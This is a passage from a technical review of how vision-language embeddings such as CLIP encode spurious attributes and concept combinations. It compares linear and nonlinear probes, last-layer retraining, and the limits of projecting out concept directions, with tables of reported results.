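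The heavily used directions tend to represent common content such as "red" or "two women". Rare content, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts, often had a direction too, but different runs found different rare directions. A spurious attribute that appears in few images may therefore have no direction that reappears across runs.

A user may not be able to remove each concept separately, even if the reconstruction is good. The list contains more directions than the embedding has dimensions, so they can't all be orthogonal, and projecting out one changes others. The autoencoder also uses a threshold to determine which directions are active, so it detects concepts nonlinearly.

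Most of the directions were active almost exclusively for either images or text. Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest that image and text directions form pairs that point in similar directions and respond to matching inputs. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*. They trained autoencoders with a small extra reward for describing an image and its caption in similar terms, and found shared directions that accounted for the entire match between images and text. The directions specific to images or text explained the modality gap.

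Their criticism of ordinary autoencoders has some support. On artificial data with known shared directions, an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.29 for recovering which concepts were active, while theirs scored 0.52. When the artificial image and text directions differed, the two methods did equally well, so the extra reward didn't appear to produce shared concepts that weren't in the data.

By either account, image vectors contain information that text vectors don't share. Dhimoïla and colleagues give cropping artefacts as an example. If these artefacts were a spurious attribute, a linear probe might detect them easily while no prompt's embedding came close to their direction.

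### Ignoring a feature without erasing it

A classifier can stop relying on a spurious feature even if the feature stays in the embedding. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained image networks as usual, then replaced only the last, linear layer with one fitted to a small dataset in which every group was equally common. This matched or outperformed more complicated methods on benchmarks such as Waterbirds. The networks had learned useful features of the birds despite the misleading backgrounds, but the original last layer had given those features too little weight.

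Four groups in two dimensions are enough to show how this works.

| | Land | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Waterbird | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

If the training data contain no waterbirds on land, the linear classifier with the widest margin predicts "waterbird" when the two coordinates sum to more than 3. A waterbird on land has a sum of 2, so the classifier gets it wrong. With all four groups in the data, the best classifier uses the second coordinate alone and is always right. The background can still be read perfectly from the coordinates, since the first minus the second is 0 on land and 2 on water.

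Retraining like this needs balanced data. Refitting on ordinary data can bring a bias back, as it did with the biographies after LEACE.

More recently, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) examines when a linear classifier can do without the missing group. The classifiers are trained on only some combinations of concepts, but must label every combination correctly and give the same probabilities whichever permitted combinations they were trained on. For concepts with two values, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh prove that each embedding must then be a sum of one vector per concept, and that changing different concepts must move the embedding in perpendicular directions.

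In the example, any three of the four groups form a permitted training set. Each embedding is already the sum of a bird vector and a background vector, but changing the bird shifts the embedding by (1, 1) and changing the background shifts it by (2, 0), and these shifts aren't orthogonal. Moving the waterbirds to (0, 1) and (2, 1) would make them orthogonal. A classifier trained without waterbirds on land would then use only the second coordinate and label that group correctly.

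Real models only partly meet these conditions. Uselis and colleagues tested versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO on images whose properties, such as shape, colour and position, varied independently. Sums of concept vectors explained about 40% to 60% of the measured variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models in which these sums explained more of the variation also classified unseen combinations better. The embedding changes for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. At a similarity of 0.1, projecting out one direction removes only 1% of the other's squared length.

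These results are encouraging for projection, but they may not extend to attributes such as gender and beards, which are related in the world and in captions. Some concepts also needed more than one dimension. Uselis and colleagues measured explained variation only within the space their linear probes used, so even a perfect score wouldn't rule out a nonlinear signal outside that space.

### When linear probes fail

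A linear probe can fail to detect a spurious feature in an embedding. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* compared linear probes with one-hidden-layer neural networks on unedited image embeddings from six medical models. The table gives the AUROC for predicting the patient's sex and race.

| | Sex, linear | Sex, neural network | Race, linear | Race, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
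| MedCLIP | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| BioViL | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| BioViL-T | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| CheXzero | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The linear probe failed on race for BioViL and BioViL-T, while the neural network did fairly well. The gap was even larger for sex with MedCLIP, where the linear probe scored 0.59 and the network 0.94. But for MedImageInsight and CXR-CLIP, the linear probe did about as well as the network on both attributes. Training a model to match images with text evidently doesn't determine whether it encodes a patient's sex or race linearly.

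An AUROC of 0.45 is below chance, so that probe may have trained badly. Testing whether the groups' average embeddings differ by more than sampling error would be a more direct check, since any real difference gives a linear probe a signal to use. The study found that the differences between groups were small and spread over many coordinates, and that plots of the two main directions of variation showed no clear pattern by sex, race or age. A linear probe can still add up many small differences, as one did for sex in MedImageInsight, reaching 0.98.

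In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much more information about combinations of features a nonlinear probe can recover than a linear one. They made images of 18 coloured shapes and embedded them with DINOv2, which was trained only on images. The probes predicted which of 64 combinations, such as a red square, were present. The table shows how much each probe reduced the error rate compared with always predicting the more common answer.

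| Probe | Combinations | Separate colours and shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 37.4% | 70.4% |
| Quadratic | 63.0% | 89.6% |
| Deep neural network | 64.4% | 91.2% |

A quadratic probe, which can multiply coordinates together, achieved nearly all of the deep network's advantage over the linear probe. Even for a simple question, such as whether anything in the picture is red, the quadratic probe recovered information that the linear probe did not.

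### What an embedding contains and what a prompt can reach

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) found in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* that CLIP's embeddings record which colour belongs to which object. CLIP nevertheless often can't tell a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere from one of a blue cube and a red sphere.

The experiments used three sets of artificial scenes with two objects each. CLIP picked the correct caption over one with the attributes swapped only 50% to 56% of the time, close to chance. But linear probes trained on the image embeddings identified the attribute of a given object with 95% to 99% accuracy. In a harder test, a linear classifier detected a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes with over 80% accuracy, even with up to 35 objects in the picture, while zero-shot classification did no better than chance.

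Linear probes could also read these pairings from the text embeddings, so the failure lies in the match between text and images. The image and text probes' weights had cosine similarities of only 0.09 to 0.20. If a text-defined direction were this far from the corresponding image direction, projecting it out would leave at least 98% of the image component. The 98% figure is only a rough guide because probe weights aren't necessarily the best directions to remove.

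The effect of a spurious attribute depends on how people use the embeddings. Suppose each photograph in a dataset shows a man and a woman, and the class correlates with which of them wears a white coat. If the result for artificial scenes also holds for photographs, a zero-shot classifier will hardly respond to who wears the coat, because it can't access that information through its prompts. But a classifier retrained on the image embeddings could learn to rely on it, and projecting out a text-defined direction would do little to prevent this.

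Alignment can be improved without retraining CLIP. Koishigarina and colleagues fitted a single matrix to the text embeddings, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. CLIP then chose the correct caption for 94% to 97% of the artificial scenes, and the similarity between image and text probe weights rose to between 0.65 and 0.78. The matrix slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures of single objects. A similar matrix might make text-defined directions more accurate for removal, but Koishigarina and colleagues tested only matching and classification.

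Removing the directions for "red" and "cube" may not remove "red cube". Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, subtracted the average vectors for the colours and shapes in each scene from its CLIP image embedding. The accuracy of new linear probes for the separate concepts fell from 94% to 5%, but probes for whole objects still reached 85%, down from 96%. A scene with a red cube contains something red, so "red" could still be recovered in two steps, by first identifying the object and then inferring its colour.

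The test is less conclusive for projection because it used each scene's labels to choose what to subtract, and that choice can itself add information. In an untrained text encoder, subtracting deliberately mismatched object vectors raised the accuracy of object probes from 60% to 93%.

A user also cannot easily work out the direction of an unfamiliar combination from its parts. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from lists of colours and shapes, then tested them on scenes made only of new combinations. The predicted image embeddings usually had the right colours and shapes but combined them into the right objects at most 20% of the time.

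This isn't an inherent limit of storing a scene in one vector. Similar models that they trained from scratch recognised new combinations almost perfectly once the training data covered enough of the possible objects (about 30% when there were at least 2,500). The formulas that best described these models' embeddings multiplied concept vectors as well as adding them. In such a model, prompts could name combinations reliably, but projecting out the separate directions for "red" and "cube" would still leave their product.
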